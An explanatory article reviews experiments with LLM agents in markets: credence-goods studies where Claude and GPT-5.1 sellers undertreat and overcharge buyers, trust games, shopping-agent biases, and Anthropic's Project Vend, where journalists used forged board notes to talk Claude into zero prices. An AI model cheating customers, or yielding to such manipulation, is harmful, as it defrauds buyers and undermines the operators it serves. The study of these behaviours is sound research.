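| None | {5,8} | {4,5} | {6,8} | {4,8} |
| Verifiability | {5,5} | {4,7} | {5,5} | {4,8} |
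| Liability | {4,7} | {5,7} | {4,8} | {4,8} |

These prices were also too high. With no rule, the lowest dear price was 5, at which a buyer who expects to be cheated gains nothing by buying. No LLM buyer approached a seller in any market without liability, whatever the seller's objective, while every buyer did under liability. The dear prices of 7 and 8 under liability are again at or near what a seller without rivals would charge.

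Under verifiability, Claude's efficiency-seeking sellers set equal markups by posting {4,8}, while its self-interested sellers posted {5,5}, which loses 1 on every expensive treatment. With GPT-5.1, the self-interested sellers set equal markups and the efficiency-seeking ones didn't. Claude's efficiency-seeking sellers posted {4,8} under all three rules, so they probably weren't responding to verifiability in particular. If either model had understood why equal markups matter, its sellers would probably have set them under verifiability with more than one prompt.

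The efficiency-seeking sellers also differ in how much they charge. Claude's sellers always posted {4,8}, which covers the cost of both treatments, whereas GPT-5.1's sellers never priced either treatment above its cost. The prompt had nearly the same wording in both studies, so the wording alone can't explain GPT-5.1's very low prices.

Treatment decisions were more alike. Claude cheated under the self-interested prompt and often under the default one, but it was mostly honest under the two social prompts. The clear exception was that fairness-seeking sellers under verifiability undertreated about half of the buyers with big problems. The prices these sellers set may partly explain this. At {5,5}, honest treatment of a big problem gives the buyer 5 and the seller −1, while cheating gives the buyer −5 and the seller 3, so neither choice leads to a nearly equal outcome.

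Under liability, the fairness-seeking and efficiency-seeking sellers posted the same prices, {4,8}, and solved every problem, so both created the full surplus of 24. But the four buyers together kept 15.68 with the fairness-seeking sellers and only 8.64 with the efficiency-seeking ones, entirely because of billing. The fairness-seeking sellers charged the honest price 98% of the time, while the efficiency-seeking ones overcharged 92% of the time. Overcharging doesn't conflict with an instruction to maximise the joint payoff, because it only moves money from buyers to sellers, so that instruction may not make sellers generous to customers.

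### Human prices without human honesty

In another part of the same study, self-interested Claude sellers faced human buyers. Some of these sellers also had 300 records from markets with human buyers and sellers added to their prompts. The study calls this training, although the model itself didn't change.

Human sellers often set equal markups. With no rule, their three most common price pairs were {4,8}, {3,7} and {2,6}, which made up nearly half of the pairs they posted. Most sellers were also honest. Around 30% intended to cheat at least one buyer, and only 15 to 20% chose to overcharge.

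| Rule | Claude without data | With data from human markets | With data from LLM markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | {3,5} | {3,7} | {4,7} |
| Verifiability | {4,7} | {4,8} | {4,4} |
| Liability | {4,8} | {4,8} | {3,6} |

Under verifiability, the human records led Claude to raise the higher price from 7 to 8, which made the markups equal. As theory predicts, more human buyers then approached a seller. About two thirds did so, the same share as with human sellers under the same rule. The sellers' earnings imply that only about half had done so at {4,7}.

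Claude still gave every customer the cheap treatment, so nobody paid the new price of 8 for the expensive one. Each customer still paid 4 for an even chance of a cure, which left them with 1 on average, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying away. Because the new prices looked better, more customers bought. The total income of a group of four customers fell from 5.17 to 4.82, while the sellers' income rose from 4.12 to 5.30.

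The format of the records helps explain this. Each record listed the prices that four human sellers had posted and which seller the buyer chose, with no information on how that seller then treated the buyer. Claude could therefore learn which prices attract people, but not that the human sellers who posted such prices mostly kept the promise implied by them.

With no rule, the human data made the offer worse for buyers by raising the price of the expensive treatment from 5 to 7. Records from LLM markets had different effects. Under verifiability, they led the seller to post prices of {4,4}, which show buyers that the seller will never want to provide the expensive treatment. Under liability, they lowered the price of that treatment from 8 to 6.

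### How much depends on the wording

The Claude sellers without any data provide an accidental test of how stable these prices are. They were the same model with the same self-interested objective as the sellers in the all-LLM markets, but their prompt said that the buyers were human, that a real person would receive the seller's earnings, and that the choices affected real people's pay. The price pair changed from {5,8} to {3,5} with no rule, and from {5,5} to {4,7} under verifiability. The sellers still chose the cheap treatment for everyone unless liability forbade it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* also notes that wording can shift the prices but mostly does not change treatment or billing.

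The evidence that these models cheat when told to be selfish is stronger than the evidence for any particular number in the price tables. The difference between {5,7} and {5,8} probably isn't meaningful. The gap under liability between 8 and the competitive price of 5 is more convincing, because two models from different companies both priced at or near the monopoly level.

Newer models are sensitive to wording too, at least when they give advice on prices. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, collected 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini for a single well-described product with a unit cost of $12. Some prompts mentioned a price that an intern, a manager or a consulting firm had supposedly suggested. Both models moved towards the suggested price, but gave it less weight the less plausible it was. When the user instead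 mentioned the price after Claude had answered and asked whether it was sure, Claude often switched to that price and rewrote its reasons to match. GPT-5.4 Mini was more cautious. The results show that a price with a sensible justification may still depend heavily on the prompt, and that the same cue can affect two models differently. They don't establish how these models would price in a market, because the study included no rivals or buyers.

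Erlei and Meub used one model and one style of prompt, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of their markets on a newer model. The nearest follow-up is *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* by Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who name the credence goods study as the work closest to their own. Their sellers choose whether to make a good or a poor product and which of the two to advertise, and the buyer discovers the truth only after paying. Sellers misrepresented quality when ratings were the only safeguard. They did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit, which they would lose if a buyer proved the claim false. This supports the finding that LLM sellers exploit what buyers can't see, but it provides no evidence on markups because the experiment fixes the price for each advertised quality. The experiment also uses GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5.1.

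## When LLM buyers enter a market and whom they trust

In Erlei and Meub's single-round markets, the GPT-5.1 buyers made 200 decisions per condition, each time choosing a seller or the outside option of 1.6. The buyers knew the market rule but not the objective in the sellers' prompts, so they could judge how a seller might treat them only from the prices.

The table shows what the average price pair in each condition was worth to a buyer. A selfish seller gives the treatment that earns it more and bills as much as the rule allows.

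| Rule | Price pair | Worth if the seller is honest | Worth if the seller is selfish | Buyers who entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | {5,7} | 4 | −2 | none |
| None | {5,8} | 3.5 | −3 | none |
| None | {4,8} | 4 | −3 | none |
| None | {2,6} | 6 | −1 | almost all |
| Verifiability | {5,9} | 3 | 3 or 0 | none |
| Verifiability | {4,7} | 4.5 | 1 | all |
| Verifiability | {6,8} | 3 | −1 | none |
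| Verifiability | {2,3} | 7.5 | 3 | all |
| Liability | {8,8}, in two conditions | 2 | 2 | all |
| Liability | {6,8} | 3 | 2 | all |
| Liability | {2,6} | 6 | 4 | all |

A buyer who follows the theory enters when the offer would be worth more than 1.6, the value of staying away, even with a selfish seller. GPT-5.1 buyers followed this rule in nine of the twelve conditions. Under liability they entered even at {8,8}, where entering is worth only 0.4 more than staying away, so they seem to have understood that a liable seller must solve the problem.

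The other three conditions are harder to explain. With no rule, almost all buyers entered at {2,6}, where a selfish seller would leave them with a payoff of −1. Under verifiability, all of them entered at {4,7} and none at {5,9}, the reverse of what they would do if they went by the markups. At {4,7} the cheap treatment has the higher markup, so a wary buyer expects a payoff of only 1, less than it gets by staying out. At {5,9} the markups are equal, and the offer is worth 3 if an indifferent seller is honest and 0 if the seller always gives the cheap treatment.

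### Low prices or distrust?

Erlei and Meub give two explanations. One is that the buyers looked only at how high the prices were. The other is that they didn't trust a seller who had no reason to cheat or to be honest.

The price explanation fits all eight conditions without liability. Buyers entered when the two prices averaged 5.5 or less and stayed out when they averaged 6 or more, though a cut-off that fits eight results is fairly easy to find once you have seen them. The explanation fails under liability, where buyers entered at an average price of 8. So buyers can't have looked at prices alone in every condition, though they may have done so when sellers were free to leave the problem unsolved.

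Distrust explains why no buyer accepted {5,9}, where the seller had nothing to gain by cheating. But it makes buyers' acceptance of {4,7} more puzzling, because the seller there did gain by cheating, and a buyer who refuses the first seller should certainly refuse the second. Distrust also can't explain why buyers entered at {2,6}.

A third possibility is that the buyers expected the worst but ignored what they could earn by staying out of the market. Such a buyer enters whenever an offer is worth more than 0, so it accepts {4,7}, which is worth 1, and rejects {5,9}, which is worth 0. This rule fits eleven of the twelve conditions, again all except {2,6}.

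Entering is worthwhile for a suspicious buyer if just one of the four sellers charges 3 for the cheap treatment, because that offer is worth 2. If most markets at {4,7} had such a seller, entering was less of a mistake than it looks from the averages.

Distrust is a good description of how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, behaved as a buyer, but a poor description of GPT-5.1. Claude's default sellers also posted {4,7} under verifiability, but no Claude buyer accepted it. Claude buyers also rejected {4,8}, where the markups are equal, and {5,5}, which is cheaper on average than the {4,7} that every GPT-5.1 buyer accepted. In all twelve conditions, Claude made the same choice as a buyer who takes the outside option into account and assumes that the seller will give the cheap treatment unless the law or the seller's own profit prevents it.

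The two studies gave their buyers slightly different prompts, however. The Claude buyers saw the comprehension questions and their own answers again just before they chose, and some of those questions involved working through hypothetical prices. This practice may have led Claude to reason more carefully about incentives.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by setting the prices directly. Suppose a buyer under verifiability can choose among these three offers:

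| Price pair | Average price | Worth if an indifferent seller is honest | Worth if an indifferent seller always gives the cheap treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3,5} | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| {2,7} | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| {3,7} | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A buyer who looks for low prices chooses {3,5}. A buyer who follows the markups chooses {3,7} if it trusts an indifferent seller and {2,7} if it doesn't. The best additional evidence so far, from Erlei and Meub's sixteen-round markets, favours the price explanation, because buyers there kept entering at low prices while sellers kept cheating them.

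### What the buyers gained and lost

Buyers who entered at {2,6} went against the theory's prediction and gained from it. The efficiency-seeking sellers who posted those prices almost never cheated, so their customers earned about 6 each, nearly four times the outside option. But buyers could not tell from the offer that these sellers were honest. With no rule, a selfish seller could also post {2,6}, give every customer the cheap treatment and charge 6 for it. It would earn 4 per customer, compared with the 1 that theory predicts for a competitive market, and its customers would lose 1 on average.

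Buyers fared worse at {4,7}. Most of the default sellers intended to undertreat, so entering was worth little more than 1. Buyers were right to avoid {5,9}, because the sellers who chose those prices also intended to undertreat, despite their equal markups.

Buyers were worse off for distrusting sellers who cared about fairness. At {6,8} under verifiability, fairness-seeking sellers intended to treat their customers honestly, which would have left each buyer with about 3 instead of 1.6. With no rule, these sellers posted {4,8}, which would have left buyers with 4 if treated honestly and 2 even if the sellers overtreated every small problem. No buyers entered either market. A buyer who sees only prices can't tell a fair seller from a selfish one who charges the same, so this loss comes from the design of the market at least as much as from the model.

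### Trust without prices

Economists have a simpler way to measure trust, the trust game. The sender receives $10 and decides how much to send to the receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver returns as much of it as they like. A selfish receiver keeps everything, so theory predicts that the sender sends nothing, whether they play once or for a known number of rounds, but people typically send about half.

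A sender profits if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled amount. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human receivers returned 37.2% on average, or about $1.12 for each dollar sent. Because this gain is small, a sender who expects only a little less than the average should keep the money.

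Yan and colleagues asked 20 LLMs what share they expected receivers to return. Each model saw five past transactions and predicted the share for a new one. The researchers then used that prediction to simulate five more transactions, showed these to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. The starting examples lose influence over the repetitions, leaving the model's own expectation. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human data, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected receivers to return less than people actually do. The results suggest that some newer models would start out more suspicious than people's behavior justifies, although the models only made forecasts about receivers in an experiment and never risked any money.

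In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had LLMs play ten rounds of a game in which they chose how much money to send to a program. The amount sent was tripled, and the program returned a fixed share of the tripled amount (nothing, half or all). Before each round, the model learned how many rounds remained and how much the program had returned on average. A sender who knew the share in advance could finish with at most $100, $150 or $300, respectively. The table shows how much of that maximum four models earned when instructed to maximise profit.

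| Model | Receiver returns nothing | Returns half | Returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 83% | 70% |
| o1-mini | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 67% | 40% |

A sender who never sends anything ends up with $100 in every case, which is 100%, 67% and 33% of the maximum. OpenAI's o1-mini got exactly these results. Both o1-mini and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They applied the textbook solution to a partner who would have repaid them generously. In one transcript, o1-mini called the situation a "one-shot game", although the prompt stated the number of rounds left.

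These two models matched the theory in the narrow sense, since sending nothing is the equilibrium against a selfish receiver. But sending nothing was a poor way to maximise profit, because a sender can find out what kind of partner it has by sending $1 in the first round. The test costs $1 if the partner returns nothing, but if the partner always returns half, the sender can earn an extra $5 in each of the nine remaining rounds. The test is worthwhile even if the sender thinks there is only a 3% chance of meeting such a partner. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned along these lines, starting with small amounts and raising them when the money came back.

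DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, so reasoning by itself doesn't destroy trust. The objective seems to matter more. When Li and colleagues told o3-mini to be helpful instead of maximising profit, it earned at least 92% of the maximum with every receiver. When they told it to seek risk, it earned the maximum with the two generous receivers and nothing with the one that returned nothing, which means it kept sending that receiver its whole $10. The risk-seeking DeepSeek-R1 still earned 57% of the maximum with that receiver.

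An older experiment had similar results. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard as they were in the winter of 2023–24. In a single round and without a persona, the chatbots trusted the receiver about as much as people did. Asking them to play a selfish or unselfish person changed their choices more than switching chatbots did. The chatbots' reactions to what the other side did looked random. Because each chatbot played both roles, this is weak evidence about trust between strangers.

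None of these experiments used a model from the second half of 2026, and o1-mini and o3-mini are long out of date. Still, a buyer agent's willingness to trust appears to depend heavily on how its owner words the goal, and a buyer told to "maximise my profit" can pass up profitable deals.

### Human buyers and LLM sellers

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, 66% of human buyers entered the market when they faced human sellers with no rule in place, far more than theory predicts at those prices. Only 44 to 50% entered when they knew the sellers were self-interested Claude agents. High prices can't be the main reason, since Claude's lowest offer, {3,5}, was below most human sellers' prices. Under liability, where buyers don't need to trust the seller, 77 or 78% entered whether the sellers were humans or Claude agents.

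The buyers were right to trust Claude less, but they still trusted it too much. These are the average total incomes of groups of four with no rule:

| Sellers | Four buyers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Claude without data, {3,5} | 3.58 | 5.19 |
| Claude with data from human markets, {3,7} | −0.29 | 9.33 |
| Claude with data from LLM markets, {4,7} | −0.79 | 10.00 |

Four buyers who all stay out of the market keep a total of 6.4. Human buyers earned less than that in every version when Claude was the seller, because Claude always gave the cheap treatment and billed for the expensive one. Claude buyers would have refused all three offers and kept the 6.4. But they would also have refused the human sellers, even though human buyers did better by trusting those sellers, earning a total of 7.4.

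### Telling buyers what the seller's agent wants

In the last part of the same study, human sellers could set their own prices and treatments or delegate both to Claude. Each seller made this decision under two arrangements. In one, Claude's objective was always to maximise the seller's payoff. In the other, the seller could choose the objective, and most chose either self-interest or the joint payoff. Each of the 610 human buyers met sellers under only one arrangement, and saw the sellers' prices and whether they had delegated. Half of the buyer groups also saw Claude's objective. The sellers didn't know that buyers might see it, so they had no strategic reason to pick a buyer-friendly one.

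| Share of buyers who entered | Objective hidden | Objective disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers chose the objective, no rule | 66% | 80% |
| Sellers chose the objective, verifiability | 68% | 83% |
| Sellers chose the objective, liability | 76% | 87% |
| Always self-interested, no rule | 70% | 56% |
| Always self-interested, verifiability | 71% | 58% |
| Always self-interested, liability | 79% | 76% |

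Disclosure attracted buyers when there was something good to disclose and put them off when there wasn't. (The last difference, from 79 to 76%, could easily be chance.)

Seeing the agents' objectives also changed whom customers chose. When there was no rule and the objectives were hidden, self-interested Claude agents won 53% of the customers, probably because they charged {3,5} while the other Claude agents charged {4,8}. Someone who pays 5 for an even chance of a cure worth 10 gains nothing on average, so these people made the same mistake as an LLM buyer who looks only at price. Once customers could see the objectives, the self-interested agents' share fell to 11%, and the share of the efficiency-seeking agents rose from 20% to 58%, even though they were more expensive. Total income rose from 52% to 74% of what was possible.

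Sellers may still prefer not to disclose their agents' objectives. With no rule, sellers earned the most, 1.9 each, when every delegating seller used a self-interested agent and buyers couldn't see its objective. They earned 1.5 when they chose the objectives and buyers could see them. Under verifiability, however, sellers earned the most when they chose the objectives freely and buyers could see them.

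The buyers could trust the disclosure because the experimenter guaranteed that it was true. A real seller could announce that its agent takes customers' interests into account and then run a selfish one, so disclosure probably needs an auditor or a regulator to verify it. Erlei and Meub's GPT-5.1 buyers were not told the sellers' objectives, so their refusal to deal with fair sellers doesn't show that they would ignore a credible statement of those objectives.

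### Choosing among many offers

The buyers described so far compared four offers, each consisting of two numbers, and could see them all at once. In an online shop, a buyer agent may first have to find the offers and decide which details to look up.

Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customer agents search for businesses and receive proposals from them. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. In theory, the order of arrival shouldn't matter to a buyer who can compare proposals without effort or expense. If many buyers favour the first proposal, sellers will compete on speed and have less reason to cut prices.

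Position on the page matters too, though less than it does for people. Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that AI agents inspect more listings than human shoppers do. The agents were least likely to open listings in the middle of the page, while people mostly neglect those at the bottom. Models that reasoned longer before choosing penalised the middle less. Labels also influence agents' choices. The agents in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) penalised sponsored products and favoured those the platform endorsed. Avoiding sponsored products could be a sensible response to the seller's incentives, or just a reaction to the word "sponsored". The agents' sensitivity to price varied sharply from one model to another.

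An agent can also miss the best offer because it doesn't look up the information it needs. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another experiment by Wadi and Ma, in which eight models bought coffee and had to request each piece of information separately. The researchers varied how clearly the instructions asked for the lowest price per weight and whether each request cost a simulated $10.

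| Instruction | Chose the lowest unit price, free requests | Chose it, $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

When the instruction was vague and requests were costly, the models often didn't ask for the package weight, which is needed to calculate a unit price.

The fall to 29% may be sensible rather than a failure. Economic theory says that a shopper should look up a detail only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of looking, and few people would pay $10 to find a slightly cheaper bag of coffee. By that standard, the models that kept asking under the specific instruction may have been wasteful, unless their user wanted the lowest unit price at any cost. The experiment is clearer evidence that a precise instruction makes agents gather the relevant facts even when doing so is expensive.

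Buyers learn some facts about a product only after they buy it. In the market built by Lei and colleagues, ten GPT-4o buyers faced ten GPT-4o sellers for ten rounds. A product advertised as good cost 8. It was worth 12 to the buyer if the claim was true and 4 if it was false, so the buyer either gained 4 or lost 4, and buying made sense only if at least half of such claims were true. When ratings were the only safeguard, sellers profited most from false claims. A buyer who worked this out would refuse everything advertised as good, and only honestly labelled poor products would sell.

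The LLM buyers bought every product on offer, although they could have declined. They had enough money to buy everything, so they never had to choose between sellers. As at {2,6}, they benefited from trusting the sellers because the sellers were more honest than theory predicts. About 13% of purchases involved a false claim, and buyers gained 2.2 per purchase on average.

When sellers could back a claim with a deposit, false claims fell to 3% of purchases and the average gain rose to 3.2. The buyers' choices can't explain the improvement, because they also bought products without a deposit. A dishonest seller could have skipped the deposit, made the false claim and kept the whole profit.

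## Why some LLM sellers price below cost

The efficiency-seeking GPT-5.1 sellers were the only ones that attracted buyers under all three market rules, and they lost money doing so. In the single-round markets, buyers and sellers together earned close to the maximum of 24. But Erlei and Meub found that the sellers' average income was negative, so the buyers received more than the total gain.

The clearest case is verifiability, where these sellers posted {2,3} on average. This is what an honest seller earns at those prices:

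| Problem | Price | Seller's cost | Seller | Buyer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Big | 3 | 6 | −3 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 4 | −1.5 | 7.5 | 6 |

A seller who attracts all four buyers therefore loses 6 on average. With no rule and under liability, the average price pair was {2,6}, which exactly covers the costs. Sellers there probably lost money because some posted prices below the average and buyers chose the cheapest sellers.

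### Losing 60 at prices that should break even

In the sixteen-round markets with no rule, the efficiency-seeking sellers' prices settled near {3,5}. An honest seller at {3,5} earns 1 on each small problem and loses 1 on each big one, so it should break even. But the four sellers in a market together lost about 60 over all sixteen rounds, while the four buyers gained 405. Each seller lost an average of 0.815 per round when buyers couldn't recognise sellers and 1.064 when they could.

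The table below uses averages published by Erlei and Meub to trace where the money went. Its first two rows give the midpoint of the two posted prices, which is what an honest seller would receive per customer if half of its customers had big problems.

| Average per customer | Sellers not recognisable | Sellers recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of prices, all sellers | 4.42 | 4.48 |
| Midpoint of prices, sellers with customers | 4.01 | 3.85 |
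| Price actually paid | 3.43 | 3.42 |
| Cost of the treatment given | 4.24 | 4.48 |
| Seller's result | −0.82 | −1.06 |

Buyers crowded onto the cheapest sellers. In a typical round, only about three in ten sellers had any customers, and each of those had more than three. This lowered the average price by 0.4 to 0.6. That was enough to remove the small profit that honest treatment and billing would have earned if buyers had spread evenly over the sellers, but it does not explain most of the loss.

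The next drop, from about 4 to 3.4, must come from billing. When buyers couldn't recognise sellers, the sellers who had customers posted average prices of {2.86, 5.16}. At these prices, an average payment of 3.43 means that only about a quarter of the bills were for the higher price, although at least half of the customers received the expensive treatment. Many customers with big problems seem to have got the expensive treatment for the price of the cheap one, which sellers are allowed to do when there is no rule. Erlei and Meub don't report this kind of undercharging, so this is an inference from averages. The results under verifiability support it, because sellers there had to bill for the treatment they gave, and payments were much closer to the posted prices.

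Overtreatment explains much of the rest in markets where buyers could recognise sellers. Sellers there gave the expensive treatment to about 32% of small problems, wasting 4 each time, which raised the average cost per customer by about 0.64. Where buyers couldn't recognise sellers, the rate was 9%, and sellers saved nearly as much by undertreating a few big problems as they wasted on overtreatment. The average cost there was still 4.24 instead of 4, perhaps because somewhat more than half of the problems were big.

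Telling GPT-5.1 to maximise the joint payoff doesn't always make it lose money. With verifiability, the same prompt produced a profit over sixteen rounds of 0.306 per seller per round when sellers weren't recognisable and 0.367 when they were.

### Price is only a transfer

A loss need not be a mistake for a seller that wants to maximise the joint payoff, because the price only divides the surplus between seller and buyer. If the buyer comes, an honest seller creates an average surplus of 6 at each of {2,3}, {2,6} and {3,7}. The 1.5 that the seller loses at {2,3} goes to the buyer. This loss counts as an error only under a goal that the seller's prompt didn't contain.

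If the buyer stays away, however, the joint payoff falls from 6 to 1.6. Erlei and Meub suggest that this is why the model puts participation first. On this account, a low price lowers the risk of losing the buyer without reducing what the seller is trying to maximize.

With no rule, the insurance can even require selling at a loss. A buyer who expects to be cheated pays at most 3, while honest treatment costs 4 on average. Because an honest seller can't prove its honesty, it has to lose at least 1 per customer on average to attract such a buyer. Under verifiability, the seller doesn't have to take a loss. A buyer at {3,7} expects a payoff of at least 2 even from a seller who gives everyone the same treatment, so {2,3} was lower than it had to be.

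The argument explains why a low price doesn't harm the objective, but not why GPT-5.1's sellers chose a low price while Claude's efficiency-seeking sellers posted {4,8}.

It is also unclear whose payoffs count. The prompt mentions only "yourself and Player B", which read literally leaves out the other three sellers. Suppose a rival offers {2,3}. If the buyer goes to the rival, the buyer keeps 7.5 and our seller earns nothing, for a sum of 7.5. If our seller wins the buyer at the same prices, it loses 1.5 and the sum is 6, so it should let the rival make the sale. Taking a customer raises the sum only while the rival's average price is above 4, so competition should push prices down to cost and no further. That fits {2,6} and {3,5} well, since both average 4, but it makes {2,3} a mistake after all.

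Overtreatment is a mistake on either reading, because it destroys surplus instead of transferring it to someone else. In the sixteen-round markets with no rule, total income was about 21.5 per round instead of 24, and when buyers could recognise sellers, overtreatment explains nearly all of the shortfall. Any argument that GPT-5.1 is bad at maximising the joint payoff should therefore rest on these unnecessary treatments, not on the seller's losses.

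### What would keep such a seller in business

A seller that loses money on every customer won't stay in business for long. Erlei and Meub write that the strategy isn't stable "without some re-distributive institution". The problem doesn't appear in their markets because sellers can't go bankrupt, so one with large losses still posts prices in the next round. If each seller at {2,3} had started with a balance of 60, one that attracted all four buyers would have run out of money after about ten rounds. Until then, it would have taken every customer from rivals whose prices cover their costs.

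One solution is a subsidy of 1.5 per customer, which the seller needs to break even. If each buyer paid this as an entrance fee, the buyer would still keep 6, one more than at the competitive price pair {3,7}. A public clinic that charges patients less than their treatment costs works in a similar way, with taxes in place of the fee.

The other solution is to tell the seller to maximise the joint payoff without losing money on average. An honest seller meets this requirement at {2,6}, and the buyer again keeps 6. The requirement doesn't reduce total surplus under verifiability or liability. With no rule, it works only if buyers trust the seller, although the GPT-5.1 buyers did enter at {2,6}. Erlei and Meub didn't test such a prompt, but their fairness-seeking sellers came close to the intended result. Over sixteen rounds, these sellers broke even when there was no rule and buyers couldn't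 recognise them, and made a profit in the other three conditions.

A firm would have to decide which of these objectives it wants before deploying such an agent. The instruction "Maximise the total payoff" gives no weight to the firm's own survival, though it sounds reasonable for a firm that cares about its customers.

### Prices below cost that lose nothing

A posted price below cost doesn't always mean a loss, since the seller may never charge it. In the sixteen-round markets with no rule and unrecognisable sellers, the self-interested sellers who had customers posted average prices of 1.12 for the cheap treatment, which costs 2 to provide, and 3.94 for the expensive one. They gave the cheap treatment and billed for the expensive one 99% of the time, earning almost 2 per customer. The average profit of all self-interested sellers, including those without customers, was 1.3 per round.

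Comparing sellers' revenue with their spending is a safer way to identify losses than looking at their list prices. By that measure, the efficiency-seeking sellers lost money, while the self-interested sellers seemed to only from their list prices.

### Mistakes and pressure from customers

Other LLM sellers have lost money while trying to make a profit. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop lost money even though the prompt told the model to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

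Claude lost some money because it didn't know its costs. Tungsten cubes had become a craze among employees, and Claude quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research, sometimes below what it paid for them. A large purchase of cubes caused the shop's steepest loss. Claude also gave in to customers who asked for discounts, and gave away a few items, including a cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

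Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant such requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude also passed up a sale that would have pleased a customer. The customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for $15 online, and Claude only promised to keep the request in mind.

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The software now always showed the model what it had paid for its stock, and the prompt required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so it is unclear how much each contributed, though Anthropic considers the compulsory checks one of the most effective changes.

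Generosity was harder to remove. Anthropic added a second Claude agent as a manager and told it to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It was the same model as the shopkeeper, so it presumably had the same weakness.

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal then tested the shop in their newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), nearly 70 journalists took part and twice persuaded Claude to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged notes of a board meeting. Claude also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and it finished more than $1,000 in debt.

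A price of zero, like {2,3}, benefits the buyer exactly as much as it costs the seller, but at zero Claude's instructions gave it no reason to accept the trade. A seller that haggles can fail in the same way by accepting an offer below its reservation price, the lowest price at which it doesn't lose money.

### Newer models and simulated businesses

In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), LLM agents ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. These failures had more to do with losing track of the business than with pricing.

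In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500, has a simulated year to make as much money as it can, and is told in the prompt that only its final bank balance counts. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that routinely sold below cost couldn't finish with balances this high, though it might still make an occasional sale at a loss.

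*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 18 models ¥100,000 and up to four online stores to run for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, ending with ¥1,431,425 on average over five runs. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. A bankruptcy needn't come from low prices, because agents also have to manage stock, returns and cash, and about a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked only 16th at avoiding fraud.

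These simulations mostly leave out the customer persuasion that emptied the newsroom shop. In E-Commerce Bench, customers follow a fixed formula based on price, season and the store's reputation, so they can't talk the agent into a discount. Vending-Bench 2 is a little harsher, since unhappy customers may demand refunds. High scores in either are good evidence that newer models can set profitable prices when customers respond predictably to price, but weaker evidence of how the same models would handle 70 journalists trying to talk them into discounts.

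Real AI-run businesses have been less successful so far, but apparently for other reasons. Andon Labs' office experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). The San Francisco store's main problem seems to be a lack of customers, judging by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

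In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test, AI agents invent and run real online businesses. Each of the 15 businesses had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026). All of them lost money, but ten made no sales, so low prices can't have caused those ten losses. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, losing $89 per business, $65 of it on advertising. Three days is also a very short time to judge any new company.

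### Losing money now to earn more later

In economic theory, a profit-seeking seller may price below cost on purpose if doing so brings in enough profit later to make up for the loss. The seller may want to drive out a rival (predatory pricing) or win customers who will stay when the price goes up (introductory pricing).

In the market with two sellers, a cost of 2 and ten buyers who value the product at 10, seller A loses 10 per round if it charges 1 and serves everyone. If B gives up after three rounds, A has lost 30 but can then charge 10 and earn 80 in a single round. But if B can come back whenever A raises its price, the two soon return to a price of 3 and a profit of 5 each. A could have earned that without the price war, so it never recovers the 30. Below-cost pricing is profitable only if something keeps the rival out or the customers loyal.

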